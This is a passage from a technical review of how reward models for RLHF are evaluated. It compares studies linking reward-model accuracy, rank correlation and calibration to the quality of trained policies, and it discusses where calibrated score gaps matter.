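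In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had nine reward models label the same 8,000 sets of 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then used DPO to train a separate copy of that model on each reward model's labels. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the resulting models. Their ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model.

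They compared these ratings with the reward models' results on their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part of PPE contains 16,038 human preferences between responses from 20 language models. Accuracy on individual pairs was the best predictor of the trained policy's rating. The correlation between the two, calculated from the published figures for the nine reward models, is about 0.7, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9.

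PPE also measures how well a reward model ranks the 20 language models. The Spearman and Kendall correlations between the reward model's ranking and the human ranking had almost no relation to how good the trained policy was. The correlation between PPE's Brier score and the final ratings, calculated from the published figures, is also close to zero. This Brier score measures confidence about which language model is better overall, so it can't show whether the gap between two responses' scores matches the share of people who prefer one of them.

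Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest Spearman correlation of the nine reward models (0.95) and tied for the best Brier score, but it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs (56.6%). The policy it trained had a rating of 1173, no higher than the untrained model's. Errors on individual responses can cancel when a reward model's scores are averaged over thousands of prompts, but DPO trains the policy on each wrong label.

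| Study | Who judged the policies | Measures compared with policy quality | Could gap size affect training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Another reward model | Accuracy, ECE and other ranking measures | Only in reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty |
| Frick and colleagues | Chatbot Arena users | Accuracy, rank correlation, Brier score for model rankings | No |
| Razin and colleagues | ArmoRM | Accuracy, reward variance | Yes |
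| Shang and colleagues | ArmoRM | Accuracy, harm-aware accuracy | Yes |
| Raychev and colleagues | Learned gold judge | Accuracy | No |

Only Wen and colleagues tested the calibration of score gaps, and only Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained policies. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared a better calibrated reward with a worse one during reinforcement learning on mathematics, but the difference in policy accuracy was not statistically significant. None of these studies recalibrated a reward model to human choices, trained one policy on the original scores and another on the corrected ones, and asked people which policy they preferred.

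### Uses that depend on calibrated gaps

The case for calibration is strongest when a developer needs the scores for something other than ranking responses, such as forecasting how often people will prefer a new policy to an old one. If the score gaps between responses are too wide, they exaggerate the predicted win rate even when the ranking is perfect.

Calibration also matters when combining rewards. Suppose response A scores 1 point higher than B for helpfulness and 1.5 points lower for safety. The sum favors B by 0.5. If the helpfulness scores are twice as large as they should be, the sum favors A by 0.5. Scale errors that would be harmless in either reward model alone can therefore change the order of responses, even in best-of-N.

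Even with calibrated scores, developers have to choose how much weight to give each reward, because agreement among raters doesn't measure importance. But calibration prevents arbitrary effects of training from changing those weights.

Calibrated scores could also help developers decide when to stop training. In the overoptimization experiments, reward scores kept rising after true quality had peaked. If the scores stayed calibrated, the predicted win rate of each new version of the policy over the previous one would fall to 50% when training stopped improving the policy, and below 50% if training began to make it worse.

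Developers need human choices on the current policy's responses to know that its scores are still calibrated. With a few hundred human comparisons between the new and old versions, they could measure the win rate directly, without scores. Calibration saves labels only if it carries over from one version to the next, or if the same few labels can correct predictions for many later comparisons.

Calibration does not help a single reward model rank responses to the same prompt. A developer who uses scores only for best-of-N or DPO labels gains more by using new human choices to correct the ranking than to adjust the size of the gaps between scores.
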